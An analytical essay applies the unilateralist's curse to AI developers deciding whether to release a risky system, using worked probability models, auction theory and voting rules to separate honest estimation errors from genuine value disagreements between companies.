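# Value disagreement and estimation error among AI developers who judge risk differently

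## The unilateralist's curse and the shared goal it assumes

The unilateralist's curse arises when any one of several actors can take a step alone and each acts on its own estimate of what the step is worth. The actor with the highest estimate then decides for all of them, and the group takes the step too often. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) sets out the problem with a simple mathematical model in which the actors share a goal and differ only because each can be wrong. Companies that develop artificial intelligence may also have different goals and disagree about how fast AI should advance, how much danger is worth accepting on the way, and whose safety counts.

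Suppose five companies have each built the same kind of AI system, and any of them could publish it for anyone to download. Publishing it would bring benefits and some chance of a catastrophe. Four companies decide not to publish, but the fifth does, and the release can't be undone.

The fifth company may have misjudged the risk. Perhaps it put the chance of catastrophe at 1% when the evidence supported 10%, and would have held back at 10%. That would be an estimation error, a gap between an actor's estimate of a fact and the truth. Or perhaps it agreed with the other four on 10% but, unlike them, thought the benefits justified that risk. That would be a value disagreement, which would remain even if all five companies held the same factual beliefs. Someone who sees only the release cannot tell which of the two led to it.

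*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) soon applied the 2016 model to AI, although the paper that introduced the model did not discuss AI companies. Armstrong pointed out that in many fields later checks catch an optimist's mistakes. For example, a researcher who forwards a doubtful drug molecule does little harm, because years of testing follow. He expected the curse to matter most where society has no such checks, and his example was future AI, a new technology with little regulation and a small chance of extreme harm.

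### The model

Suppose *N* actors are each deciding whether to take a step whose true value is *V\**. *V\** is a single number, positive if the step would do good on balance and negative if it would do harm, and it is the same whoever takes the step. No actor knows *V\**. Each actor's estimate equals *V\** plus a random error *d*, independent of the other actors' errors, and each takes the step if its own estimate is above zero.

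Now take a harmful step, so that *V\** is below zero. An actor wrongly goes ahead when its error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero, which means an error greater than −*V\**. Write *F*(*x*) for the probability that an error is no larger than *x*. Then a single actor holds back with probability *F*(−*V\**). The world avoids the step only if every actor holds back, and because the errors are independent, the probability of that is *F*(−*V\**) multiplied by itself *N* times. The probability that at least one actor goes ahead is what remains:

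*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V\**)^*N*

Bostrom and colleagues apply the formula to a step with a value of −1 and independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so the harm is as large as a typical error. A single actor holds back about 84.1% of the time, and the probability that N actors all hold back is about 0.841^N.

| Actors able to take the step | Probability that at least one takes it |
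|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% |
| 3 | 40.4% |
| 4 | 49.9% |
| 5 | 57.8% |
| 10 | 82.2% |
| 20 | 96.8% |

(Bostrom and colleagues write that the probability passes 50% at four actors. It falls just short there and passes 50% at five.)

So of five companies that would each err less than one time in six, at least one releases a harmful system more often than not. This probability depends heavily on how bad the step is. It drops to about 11% if the step's true value is −2 and rises to about 84% if it is −0.5. The curse is strongest for mildly bad steps, because somebody nearly always makes a large enough mistake.

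Good steps have no comparable problem. The group misses a step worth +1 only if all five actors err on the side of caution, which happens in about one in ten thousand cases.

This can happen even if no actor is an optimist by temperament. In the model, each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. As the group grows, the average estimate tends toward the true value, but the highest estimate tends to rise further above it. With five actors and a step worth −1, the highest estimate averages about +0.16, which makes a harmful step look beneficial. Economists call the same pattern in auctions the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates the object's value wins it and pays too much.

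### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" to counter the curse. Under it, an actor who cares about the common good and could take or block a step alone should become less likely to do so, by enough to offset the group's tendency to do so too often. They describe three ways to comply with it.

One remedy is to share information before anyone acts. If the five companies pooled their evidence and acted on the average of their estimates, their errors would partly cancel, and the probability of releasing the system worth −1 would fall from 57.8% to about 1.3%. Bostrom and colleagues do not expect this to be possible everywhere, because sharing takes time, the parties may not know who the others are, and the information itself is sometimes dangerous. They also observe that people often still disagree about a project after a thorough briefing and a joint discussion.

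An actor can also correct its own estimate without talking to anyone. Its choice makes a difference only if nobody else goes ahead, so the fifth company should ask what release is worth given that four equally competent companies have decided against it. Their decisions are strong evidence. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* recasts the problem in game theory, and a worked case in the same style shows how strong the evidence can be. Suppose release is as likely to be good as bad at the outset, and each company's impression is right three times in four. One favourable impression against four unfavourable ones then leaves a 1 in 28 chance that release is good.

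According to the essay, this argument for restraint fails if every company follows it and holds back whatever its own impression, because the others' restraint then carries no information. The game still has a stable solution, in which a company with a favourable impression releases only some of the time (about 43% in this example).

Bostrom and colleagues express the correction as a higher threshold for action. They let the true values of possible steps vary, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, keep the errors as before, and calculate how high an estimate should be before an actor goes ahead, if all actors follow the same rule. The threshold is 0 for a lone actor, 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. With four actors, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that at least one of them takes a step worth −1 from 49.9% to 8.8%. It also lowers the chance that at least one takes a step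 worth +1, from 99.9% to 93.8%. Bostrom and colleagues class this remedy as epistemic deference, which means moving one's belief toward the beliefs of others because their judgment is evidence. They doubt that many people could carry out the calculation in practice, partly because the value of a real step seldom comes as a single number that everyone can compare.

Under the remaining remedy, an actor follows the group's decision while keeping its own view of what would be best. Bostrom and colleagues call this moral deference, with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought." Many rules would work. Their deliberately silly example is a norm that only the tallest person able to take the step may decide on it. Five actors who followed this norm would err 15.9% of the time, as often as a single actor. A majority vote among the five would err about 3.1% of the time, since at least three of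 them would have to make the same mistake at once. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether people who could not take the step themselves should also have a vote. Laws and professional customs can also get actors to follow a group decision. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety together, and the moratorium held until the Asilomar Conference produced guidelines in February 1975.

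Pooling and adjusting estimates both depend on the other four companies estimating the thing that the fifth company cares about. In that case, each of the four refusals is evidence against release. But if the four weighed the outcomes by a different standard, their refusals are weaker evidence, or perhaps none, about what release is worth by the fifth company's standard.

### Where the common goal enters

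The notation already includes the condition, because *V\** has no index for the actor. All actors are estimating the same true value, and an actor whose estimate is far above it has by definition made a mistake.

The text of the 2016 paper, like its notation, assumes that the actors share a goal. Bostrom and colleagues suppose at the outset that the actors are motivated only by concern for the common good, and they stress that the actors disagree only about how much the step would contribute to it. They use this to distinguish their problem from the winner's curse, in which each bidder wants the object only if it is worth the price *to her*. Even the principle of conformity applies only to someone who acts out of concern for the common good.

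Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) state the assumption most plainly in the notes to an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*: "We assume that all agents share a single utility function". A utility function assigns every outcome a number for how good it is, so actors who share one agree on how outcomes rank and how much better one is than another. Armstrong (2012) had supplied the mathematics behind that note in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*. His agents agree on how good or bad each outcome is and cannot communicate. He proved that if they all follow the best shared strategy, none can do better by departing from it alone. The proof depends on shared preferences, because an agent with the same utility function as everyone else gains from a departure only if the whole group gains. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* disputes how far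 the curse applies when actors are fully rational, but it also assumes that each outcome gives all actors the same payoff.

In a 2013 note, Bostrom and colleagues set self-interest aside. They write that a self-interested actor can go wrong from the point of view of the common good, either because its own interests conflict with it or because it has overestimated how much it would benefit. In another note from that year, they decline to say what the common good consists in. It includes the wellbeing of people and other morally significant individuals, but need not be the sum of that wellbeing. How wellbeing is distributed might also matter, and some initiatives might have value apart from anyone's wellbeing.

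This neutrality lets the reader choose any conception of the common good, but only if all the actors in a given case share it. One company might care about total wellbeing, while another cares a great deal about how wellbeing is distributed. The note on the common good allows either conception, but two such companies in the same model would not share a utility function. The note on self-interest does not cover them either, because neither company is selfish. Both sincerely want what is best for everyone but disagree about what that is.

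Bostrom and colleagues came close to this case in 2013, when they asked whether their principle of conformity might help the wrong people. They imagined mafia bosses, any of whom could break up a cartel by leaving it. A note allows that the bosses might believe they act for the common good, though they presumably do not. They might then try to comply with the principle and so hold the cartel together. The example suggests that people can believe they serve the common good while having an unusual idea of what it is.

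The historical examples in the 2016 paper also vary in how clearly they fit the model's assumption of a shared goal. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that uranium fission could produce an explosive chain reaction. He at first resolved to tell no one, but confided in colleagues after war broke out, which set off the British atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had made two factual errors, overestimating the German nuclear threat and underestimating the likelihood that the United States would use the bomb offensively. The case of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, is harder to classify. Its staff pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it, believing that nuclear secrecy fuelled the Cold War by leaving policy to a security elite without proper public scrutiny. That belief is partly a claim about what secrecy causes, but it may also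 express how much they valued public control of nuclear policy. A government that agreed with them about the effects of secrecy could still have given more weight to the danger of new nuclear states.

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge only once that value differences and estimation errors can be mixed, when they discuss actors who can block a step alone. In that case the most pessimistic estimate decides, rather than the most optimistic. For example, each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. Some vetoes, they write, presumably reflect differences in national interest, while others may reflect different estimates of what a resolution would do for the common good. Stated reasons don't reliably show which, because governments often appeal to the common good to defend a veto. The United States defended its 2011 veto of a resolution condemning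 Israeli settlements on the ground that the resolution would hinder peace talks. That may have been its honest estimate or a respectable way to protect an ally, and it would have cast the same vote in either case.

The fifth company's release can be read in the same two ways. If the company shared the other four's goal and misjudged the risk, the 57.8% figure and the remedies both apply. But if it judged the risk as accurately as they did and weighed it differently, there is no single *V\** that its estimate could exceed. Does the group still act too often in that case, and if so, by whose standard?

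## What separates a value disagreement from an estimation error

A little arithmetic separates the two possible explanations of the fifth company's release. Let *B* be how good success would be and *L* how bad a catastrophe would be, both compared with not releasing the system, which counts as zero. If the company puts the probability of catastrophe at *p*, it expects release to be worth

(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*

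and it goes ahead if this is above zero. That happens when

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

The fraction on the right is the company's risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which it would still go ahead. If a company considers catastrophe nineteen times as bad as success would be good, its threshold is 1/20, or 5%. The company's estimate of the probability is *p*, and its values determine *B* and *L*, so it may go ahead because its estimate is low or because its threshold is high.

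### Four developers

Imagine four developers, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Elm, that have each built the same system. All of them value success at 1.

Alder puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% and considers a catastrophe 19 times as bad as success would be good. Its threshold is therefore 5%, so it refuses to proceed. Birch has the same values but estimates the probability at 2%, so it proceeds. Cedar agrees with Alder on the 10% and also considers a catastrophe worse than success would be good, but by a factor of 4 rather than 19. Its threshold is therefore 20%, and it proceeds too.

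Elm counts the "catastrophe" as a gain of 0.5. Perhaps the event that the others fear is the replacement of humanity by AI, and Elm would prefer that to having no advanced AI at all. Its *L* is then −0.5, and release looks worthwhile to it even if *p* is 100%. (The formula gives Elm a threshold of 200%, which no probability can reach.)

| Developer | Estimate of *p* | *L* | Risk threshold | Value of release at its own estimate | Value of release at *p* = 10% |
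|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 10% | 19 | 5% | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Birch | 2% | 19 | 5% | +0.6 | −1.0 |
| Cedar | 10% | 4 | 20% | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Elm | any | −0.5 | none | at least +0.5 | +0.95 |

Suppose the true figure is 10% and all four developers come to accept it. Only Birch changes its decision. Birch had made an estimation error, while Cedar and Elm have a value disagreement with Alder. Release is worth −1 by the values that Alder and Birch share, like the harmful step in the calculations of Bostrom and colleagues. The same release at the same risk is worth +0.5 by Cedar's values.

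### The test of agreed facts

The example suggests asking whether the dispute would continue if the parties agreed on the facts. If it would, at least part of it concerns values.

The distinction behind this test goes back to the American philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson, who in the 1940s separated disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* quotes his example of a boy named John, whose mother doesn't want him to play football because it is dangerous. John agrees with her about the dangers but wants to play anyway, which puts him in the same position as Cedar.

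Stevenson thought that moral disputes nearly always involve disagreement in both belief and attitude, and that each affects the other. New beliefs can change attitudes, as when employees turn against a chief executive after learning what she earns. But he also thought that many disputes about values might never be resolved, even as scientific knowledge grows.

The result of the test depends on which facts the parties agree on. If all four developers accepted a probability of 3%, all four would release the system. Between 5% and 20%, Alder and Birch would hold back while Cedar and Elm went ahead. Above 20%, only Elm would go ahead. So agreeing on a probability can end a dispute but leave a value difference hidden, if everyone would make the same decision at that probability. A fairer test compares what each developer would do across a range of probabilities.

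A developer can also differ from Alder in both ways, for example by having Birch's estimate of 2% and Cedar's loss of 4. Correcting its estimate to 10% would remove a mistake but wouldn't change what it does.

For a disagreement to be about values, the parties have to agree on what would happen as well as on *p*, because *B* and *L* also depend on facts, such as how many diseases a successful system would cure and whether a catastrophe would kill a million people or everyone. Cedar might count a catastrophe as a loss of 4 only because it expects most people to survive one. Its dispute with Alder would then be factual, even though both put *p* at 10%.

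"Facts" here must mean non-moral facts. Moral realists believe that there are objective moral truths, so a realist could say that Cedar has made a factual mistake about how much a catastrophe matters. *Are There Even Any Value Differences At All?*, which otherwise argues from ordinary facts, points out that on this view every value difference is a disagreement about a fact. No dispute would then count as a value disagreement, but Alder and Cedar would be no closer to agreeing. The test does not require deciding whether moral realism is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), realists and their opponents can largely agree on which disputes are typical moral disagreements, whatever they think such disagreements consist of.

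Philosophers also use a stricter version of the test. *An Alternative to Relativism* calls a disagreement deep if it would persist between people who were fully informed and made no reasoning errors. This version excludes disputes in which people accept the same facts but haven't thought through their implications.

### Differing priors

Two companies can share all their evidence, reason about it correctly, and still arrive at different probabilities. This happens if they start from different priors, the probabilities they assign before seeing the evidence.

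Suppose that Alder initially gave the system a 50% chance of being dangerous, while Birch put the chance at about 15.5%. Both then see the system pass a safety test that a safe system is nine times as likely to pass as a dangerous one. By Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, Alder should now believe 10% and Birch 2%. These are the estimates in the table, but now neither company has misread anything, and the test result alone does not support either figure.

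A difference of this kind comes from *p* rather than from values, because Birch would refuse too if it adopted Alder's 10%. It also isn't noise, because it doesn't come from a random slip that a second look would correct.

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon priors require origin disputes*, argued that rational people who agree closely enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. On this view, Birch should ask why it started at 15.5% and Alder at 50%. If the difference comes from the cheerfulness of Birch's founders, which has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, Birch has no reason to trust its own prior over Alder's. Under Hanson's condition, Birch could keep its prior only if it had some basis for believing that the process behind it was substantially better at tracking the truth.

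*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a later discussion of the argument, judges it "not clearly right" but worth careful thought. Even if it is right, real people may not follow it. *Are Disagreements Honest?*, which Hanson co-wrote, attributes typical disagreements partly to random influences on belief and partly to priors that lead each person to think he reasons better than others. Two developers with priors like that could know all about each other's evidence and still disagree.

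Differing priors therefore need their own category, and the test needs two steps to identify them. First, the parties share their evidence and correct any mistakes in reasoning. If they still disagree, they then assume the same probability for the sake of argument.

| Source of the dispute | Does it survive shared evidence and sound reasoning? | Does it survive the same probability? |
|---|---|---|
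| Missing evidence or faulty reasoning | No | No |
| Differing priors | Yes | No |
| Different values | Yes | Yes |

With enough evidence, Alder and Birch would come to agree on the risk, since neither started out certain and both revise their estimates after each further test. But if release can't be undone, the decisive evidence may come too late to use.

### Profit, consciousness and rivals

Private profit can also keep the parties in dispute after they agree on the facts. A company might weigh the public consequences exactly as Alder does and accept the 10% estimate, but expect success to bring it profits that it values at 2. Its *B* is then 3 and its threshold about 13.6%, so it releases the system.

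This is a value disagreement under the test, because the company weighs the outcomes differently from Alder. It isn't a moral disagreement, though, because the company could admit that release is bad for the world and go ahead for the money. Stevenson's idea of attitude covers such cases because it includes ordinary wants and interests. In one of his examples, a union wants higher wages and a company opposes them, and neither needs an unusual theory of what is good. To separate profit from moral conviction, one can ask whether the developer would still favour release if somebody else collected the profit. Cedar would, but the company, which shares Alder's view of the public good, would not.

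Money can also influence a company's estimate of *p*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists self-interest among the factors that distort moral judgment, and Stevenson observed that people's wishes affect their beliefs, as when they persuade themselves that they will win the lottery. A company with much to gain may sincerely estimate *p* at 2%. Its dispute with Alder would end if it accepted the higher figure, but it has a financial motive to reject that figure.

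Disagreements about consciousness are harder to classify, because who matters morally depends on a factual question. Suppose Elm welcomes the replacement of humanity only because it believes the AI systems would be conscious and live well. If it became convinced that they would feel nothing, its *L* might rise from −0.5 to 19, and it would refuse at 10%. In that case Elm and Alder could share the principle that every conscious being matters and disagree only about which beings are conscious. Agreeing on that question could end their dispute, while agreeing on *p* would not.

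Elm might instead value what AI would achieve whether or not anything experienced it. Or Alder might care about the survival of humans in particular, however happy their successors were. In either case, the dispute would continue even if the companies agreed on whether the systems were conscious. One could test for such a difference in values by asking each company what it would choose if the systems were conscious and what it would choose if they were not. The companies can answer this as a thought experiment, even though there is no agreed way to establish whether an AI system is conscious. In practice, each may fall back on its prior belief about whether the systems are conscious.

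A developer may also say that it would rather wait, but that a rival would then win, which would be worse. This changes the calculation, because holding back no longer has a value of zero. Suppose Alder believes that a less careful competitor may release a similar system that carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, and that Alder can prevent this only by releasing first. By Alder's values, the rival's release would be worth −2, against −1 for its own. Alder should therefore release if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do so otherwise, even though the 10% risk from its own system is twice its ordinary threshold.

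Only factual beliefs changed Alder's decision here. Alder could be wrong about the rival's intentions or carelessness, or about its own power to prevent the release by going first. If Alder learned that the rival's system was no more dangerous than its own, and that the rival might well hold back, Alder would hold back too.

But Alder might object to the rival's success itself. Suppose both systems carry a 10% risk, and Alder counts the rival's success as a loss of 1 instead of a gain of 1. The rival's release would then be worth −2.8 by Alder's values, and Alder would go first if it put the chance of that release above about 36%. Counting the rival's success as a loss may still rest on a factual belief, for instance that the rival would use its system to entrench a dictatorship. If the rival had no such plan and Alder still counted its success as a loss, the disagreement would be about values.

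### The case that most value differences are factual

All of these cases can look like clashes of values but turn out to depend on a disagreement about facts. Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and essayist, argued in July 2018 that this is common and that few value differences are as fundamental as they seem. He was answering the blogger Ozy, who had written that conservatives disagreed with Ozy about goals, not just about how to reach them.

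Alexander thought that people infer strange values from strange actions too quickly. His extreme example was the hijackers of September 11, 2001. He wrote that he might have been prepared to act as they did, with his values unchanged, if he had believed in their version of Islam and thought that the West was destroying it and that a spectacular attack would set off a worldwide uprising. He didn't claim to know that the hijackers thought this way, only that the attack alone couldn't show whether their values or their beliefs about the world were different from his.

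Alexander was also sceptical of the principles people profess. Americans who say their country should look after only its own citizens have supported disaster relief for Japan. Those who say foreigners matter equally seldom propose moving the health budget for poor Americans to clinics in Africa, where the money would do more good. He concluded that most people have both instincts, to different degrees.

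His follow-up, *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics* (2018), suggests how these differences arise. Punishment deters crime, but people can punish out of anger at wrongdoing without understanding deterrence. The anger becomes the idea that justice requires suffering, and some people come to value that suffering even where it deters nobody. Others keep judging punishment by whether it works. On this account, people's values often differ because the same process has gone further in some of them than in others. Similarly, a developer might begin by valuing technical progress for what it does for people and end up valuing it for its own sake.

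*Are There Even Any Value Differences At All?* suggests that people may share a long list of conditional judgments and disagree about whether the conditions hold. It cites two polls of Republicans taken before an American strike on Iran. In a YouGov poll, 23% favoured a strike. In a CNN poll, whose question included a condition that the essay takes to be about whether Iran was seeking a bomb, only 27% were opposed. Many respondents' answers seem to have depended on what Iran was doing.

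The comparison is loose, since the polls asked different questions of different people. It also isn't enough to support the essay's thesis. Alder and Cedar both hold the conditional judgment that release is right if the risk is low enough. Both would release a perfectly safe system and refuse to release one certain to cause a catastrophe, but they disagree at a 10% risk because they set different limits on acceptable risk. The essay eventually gives another reason to doubt its own thesis. If people refuse to revise their picture of the world because doing so would hurt them socially, perhaps that refusal is itself a value.

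Alexander's more moderate claim, that values differ by degrees, is plausible. But a small difference is enough to divide two developers if the risk falls between their thresholds. A developer that counts a catastrophe as a loss of 8 has a threshold of about 11.1%, and one that counts it as a loss of 10 has a threshold of about 9.1%. If the risk is 10%, the first would go ahead and the second would not. A government can compromise between two parties that want different amounts of foreign aid, but there is no middle amount to settle on when the decision is whether to publish a system for anyone to download.

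Explaining where a value came from does not make it go away. In a dialogue in the follow-up essay, a character who wants wrongdoers to suffer concedes that this desire is a misfiring of an old instinct for keeping communities safe. He replies that his opponent's love of Yellowstone National Park is a misfiring of an old instinct for finding food, and that neither of them intends to give up what they value. Alexander himself thought such differences were real but understandable.

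Some researchers have looked for value differences that differences in factual belief can't explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1954 study in which the philosopher Richard Brandt found that the Hopi, a Native American people, differed from white Americans in basic moral attitudes. He didn't think their non-moral beliefs could account for this. John Doris and colleagues later drew on research into a "culture of honor" in the American South, which permits harsh responses to minor insults. They argue that Northerners and Southerners might well still disagree about such violence under ideal conditions, but they call the conclusion tentative. Critics reply that more systematic reflection might have removed the difference. According to the encyclopedia, it is too early to estimate confidently how much disagreement would persist under ideal conditions, because philosophers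 haven't agreed on what counts as a fault in moral reasoning.

Ozy later returned to the subject in *On The Convergence of Human Ethics At Reflective Equilibrium*, considering whether people would agree on ethics if they knew everything relevant and had thought it through calmly and consistently. Ozy hopes so but reaches no firm conclusion. One worry is that a person who enjoys dominating others could consistently want a society in which he oppresses people and nobody oppresses him, and learning more facts would not obviously change his mind.

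Alexander's best counterexample to his own argument was a disagreement with a former girlfriend. They agreed on nearly every political and social question, but she thought it morally good to create additional happy people and he did not. He wrote that they debated this perhaps a dozen times and came no closer to agreement. The question matters directly to AI risk because it affects whether human extinction would be bad only because of the harm to people alive at the time, or also because future generations would never exist. Both of them cared about the welfare of others, and *Beware frictions from altruistic value differences* treats such differences as sure to persist among people who are trying to help.

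A commenter on the follow-up essay proposed setting aside disputes about means by asking whether you would want to live in a communist's or a devout Catholic's utopia if it already existed and worked as advertised. Another commenter objected that the question makes little sense because utopias assume people very different from the ones we know. The first replied that not wanting people to be changed in that way is itself a difference in values. Advanced AI makes the exchange less fanciful, since developers disagree partly about what kind of world they are trying to bring about and who should live in it.

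Alexander (2018), in *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, explained why agreement in ordinary life is a poor guide to whether people agree on more extreme questions. He compared moral systems to San Francisco Bay Area train lines. Several lines share a track between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so a passenger on that stretch can take any of them. Further on, one goes to Richmond and another goes in the opposite direction to Warm Springs. Moral systems likewise agree that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong, but they disagree about what to do with the power to remake the world. Two developers could therefore agree on every product they had released and still disagree about whether AI should replace humanity.

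## What happens to the curse when goals differ

So far the model has no room for a company that judges the risk correctly and weighs it differently. One extra term makes room for it. Let *V\** now be what the step is worth on some reference view, say the average outlook of the companies in the industry. Each company judges the step to be worth

*V\** + *b* + *e*

and acts if the total is above zero. Here *b* is the company's value difference from the reference view and *e* is its estimation error. Both vary from company to company.

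If a step has a *V\** of −1, a company with no value difference and an error of +1.2 judges it to be worth +0.2, goes ahead, and does harm by its own values. A company with no error and a value difference of +1.2 also judges the step to be worth +0.2 and goes ahead, but the result is good by that company's values.

The model treats the extra term, *b*, as fixed, which is reasonable only while the parties discuss one step at roughly one level of risk. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, release was worth −1 by Alder's values and +0.5 by Cedar's, so Cedar's *b* is +1.5 if Alder's values are the reference view. At a 2% risk the gap shrinks to 0.3, because a dispute about how bad a catastrophe would be matters less when a catastrophe is unlikely.

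### Three groups that look the same from outside

Suppose again that there are five companies, *V\** is −1, and the companies' judgments have a standard deviation of 1. If value differences and errors are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up to the total variance of 1. That total could come entirely from error, entirely from values, or half from each. If it is half from each, *b* and *e* each have a standard deviation of about 0.71.

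With normal distributions, the sum behaves the same way in all three groups, and the chance that somebody acts is 57.8%, as in the original model. An observer who only counted releases could not tell the groups apart.

Stratospheric geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, can illustrate either extreme. Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty nations that could do it. Nineteen decide against it, and one goes ahead because it estimates that the benefits exceed the costs. Weitzman (2015) describes a similar case in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, but nobody in it has to be mistaken. A country that fears flooding or failing harvests acts to meet its own needs, and other countries suffer as a result. He calls this a "free-driver" problem, by contrast with free-riding, because geoengineering is so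 cheap that one country could do it for everyone, and he cites an estimate of about eight billion dollars a year.

The three groups differ once the companies share all their evidence. Each company then has the same estimate of *V\**, based on the average of the five errors, and adds its own *b* to it.

If all the differences are errors, the average error has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45. The companies go ahead only if the average error exceeds 1, which has the 1.3% probability given earlier. If all the differences are in values, there are no errors to remove, so every company judges the step as before and the chance that at least one acts is still 57.8%.

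In the mixed group, the five errors each have a variance of 0.5, so their average, *m*, has a variance of 0.1. A company goes ahead if its *b* is greater than 1 − *m*. If *m* is zero, each company holds back 92.1% of the time and all five do so 66.4% of the time, so the chance that at least one acts is 33.6%. That chance rises to about 58% if *m* is +0.3 and falls to about 15% if *m* is −0.3. Averaged over all values of *m*, it is about 37%.

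| Source of the differences | Each company acts on its own judgment | All evidence shared | *V\** known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All error | 57.8% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Half error, half values | 57.8% | 37% | 33.6% |
| All values | 57.8% | 57.8% | 57.8% |

Even perfect knowledge would leave the mixed group with a one in three chance of a release that is bad on the reference view. The figures also assume that a company's values don't affect its estimates. If companies that care less about the danger also tend to underestimate it, the risk goes up. With a correlation of 0.5 between *b* and *e* in the mixed group, the chance before any sharing that somebody acts rises from 57.8% to about 69%.

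### What a lone company should infer from the others' restraint

In the earlier example, four refusals against one favourable impression left only a 1 in 28 chance that release was good, if each impression was right three times in four. Keep the same accuracy, but suppose each of the other four companies has a 50% chance of holding values that rule out release whatever the evidence. Each then refuses 87.5% of the time if release is bad by the fifth company's standard, and 62.5% of the time if it is good. One refusal now multiplies the odds that release is bad by 1.4 instead of 3, and four refusals multiply them by about 3.8 instead of 81. Combined with the fifth company's own favourable impression, the four refusals leave a 44% chance that release is good. If all four companies were certain to refuse whatever the evidence, their refusals provide no evidence, and the fifth company's own impression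 leaves a 75% chance that release is good.

Companies that can compare numbers, and have no strong prior expectation about *V\**, can be more exact. If *s* is the share of the variance that comes from error, a company's own estimate of *V\** has a variance of *s*, because the company knows its own values and can set them aside. Another company's overall judgment, used as an estimate of *V\**, has a variance of 1, because it also reflects that company's values. The standard way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, so the other company's judgment should count *s* times as much as one's own estimate. It gets equal weight if all the differences come from error, half the weight in the mixed group, and no weight if they all come from values.

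Suppose the fifth company judges release to be worth +0.5 and the other four each judge it to be worth −1. If the differences come entirely from estimation error, the fifth company should use the plain average of all five judgments, −0.7, and not release. If they come entirely from differing values, it should keep its own figure of +0.5 and release.

In the mixed group, whether the company should go ahead depends on the value difference included in its +0.5. If that difference was +0.3, its own estimate of *V\** was +0.2. Counting the other four at half weight lowers that to −0.6, and adding the value difference back gives −0.3, so it should hold back. If the difference was +1, its own estimate of *V\** was −0.5. The same weighting lowers that to about −0.83, and adding the value difference back gives about +0.17, so it should go ahead. A company can follow this rule only if it can tell its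 values from its optimism, which is hard.

The share of error also determines how much the keenest company is likely to overestimate. Among five companies, the highest judgment is on average 1.16 above *V\**. All of that distance is overestimation if the differences come entirely from error, half of it (about 0.58) in the mixed group, and none of it if they come entirely from values.

Auction theorists call the two extremes common values and private values. Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, describe auctions of mineral rights, which are worth roughly the same to every bidder, although nobody knows how much ore is in the ground. The winner's curse arises in such auctions, and petroleum engineers blamed it for oil companies' low profits on offshore tracts in the 1960s. With private values, each bidder knows what the object is worth to her. In an ascending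 auction, the bidder who values it most then wins, pays what it was worth to the runner-up, and has no reason to regret winning. Milgrom and Weber's general model covers both extremes and the cases in between, such as a painting that a buyer may enjoy and later resell. Bidders who are unsure of an object's value can learn from when their rivals drop out, as the fifth company can learn from four refusals. The mixed case may well be the usual one, since Goeree and Offerman (1999), in *Competitive Bidding in Auctions with Private and Common Values*, write that the objects in most auctions have features of both kinds.

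### Too often by whose standard?

A company that acts on its values by releasing a system can harm others in a way that the winner of a private-value auction does not. The winner of an auction pays for the object, and the losers keep their money. When the keenest company publishes a dangerous system, it bears only part of the harm, and the four that refused have to live with the result. This harm to people who had no part in the decision is called an externality.

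In the original model, a group acted too often if it took steps with a negative *V\**. When values differ, whether a group acts too often depends on whose values are used to judge it. A release decided on without estimation error is never a mistake by the acting company's own values, but it still counts as excessive by the values of a company that opposes it.

One possible standard is the average of the companies' values. If all the differences are value differences, the average of the five judgments is above zero about 1.3% of the time, yet somebody acts 57.8% of the time. By this standard the group still acts far too often, by the same margin as before. The companies could reduce how often anyone acts to 1.3% by binding themselves to act on the average judgment. The arithmetic would be the same as for averaging errors, but the average would be a compromise between values rather than a better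 estimate of a fact, and a company with unusual values would lose by it.

An average also needs a common unit, but Alder and Cedar each set their own scale for the −1 and +0.5 by valuing success at 1. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (Csaszar and Eklund, 2026), a paper on how a company's preferences arise from those of its members, mentions the old objection that comparing strength of preference between people is intractable.

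Majority opinion needs no common unit, because it only counts who is for and who is against. Three or more of the five companies favour the step about 3.1% of the time, so in roughly 55% of cases somebody acts against the majority. The majority and average standards nearly agree here because the model spreads value differences evenly around zero, but they can conflict. If four companies value a release at −0.5 and the fifth values it at +3, the average is +0.2, which makes the release right by that standard even though four of the five companies oppose it.

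Weitzman proposes a voting rule that takes some account of how much is at stake. He gives weight λ to a party's loss when others take a step it opposes, and 1 − λ to its loss when they fail to take a step it wants. Suppose a fraction *q* of the parties wants the step. The loss is λ(1 − *q*) if the step is taken and (1 − λ)*q* if it isn't, so taking it is better only if *q* is greater than λ. If an unwanted step is three times as bad as a missed one, λ is 0.75, and at least four of the five companies would have to agree. In his fuller model, where countries choose how much geoengineering to do, a supermajority rule reaches the socially best outcome without any payments between countries, though he stresses that this depends on very strong assumptions. Somebody also has to choose λ, and companies that disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be will probably disagree about λ too.

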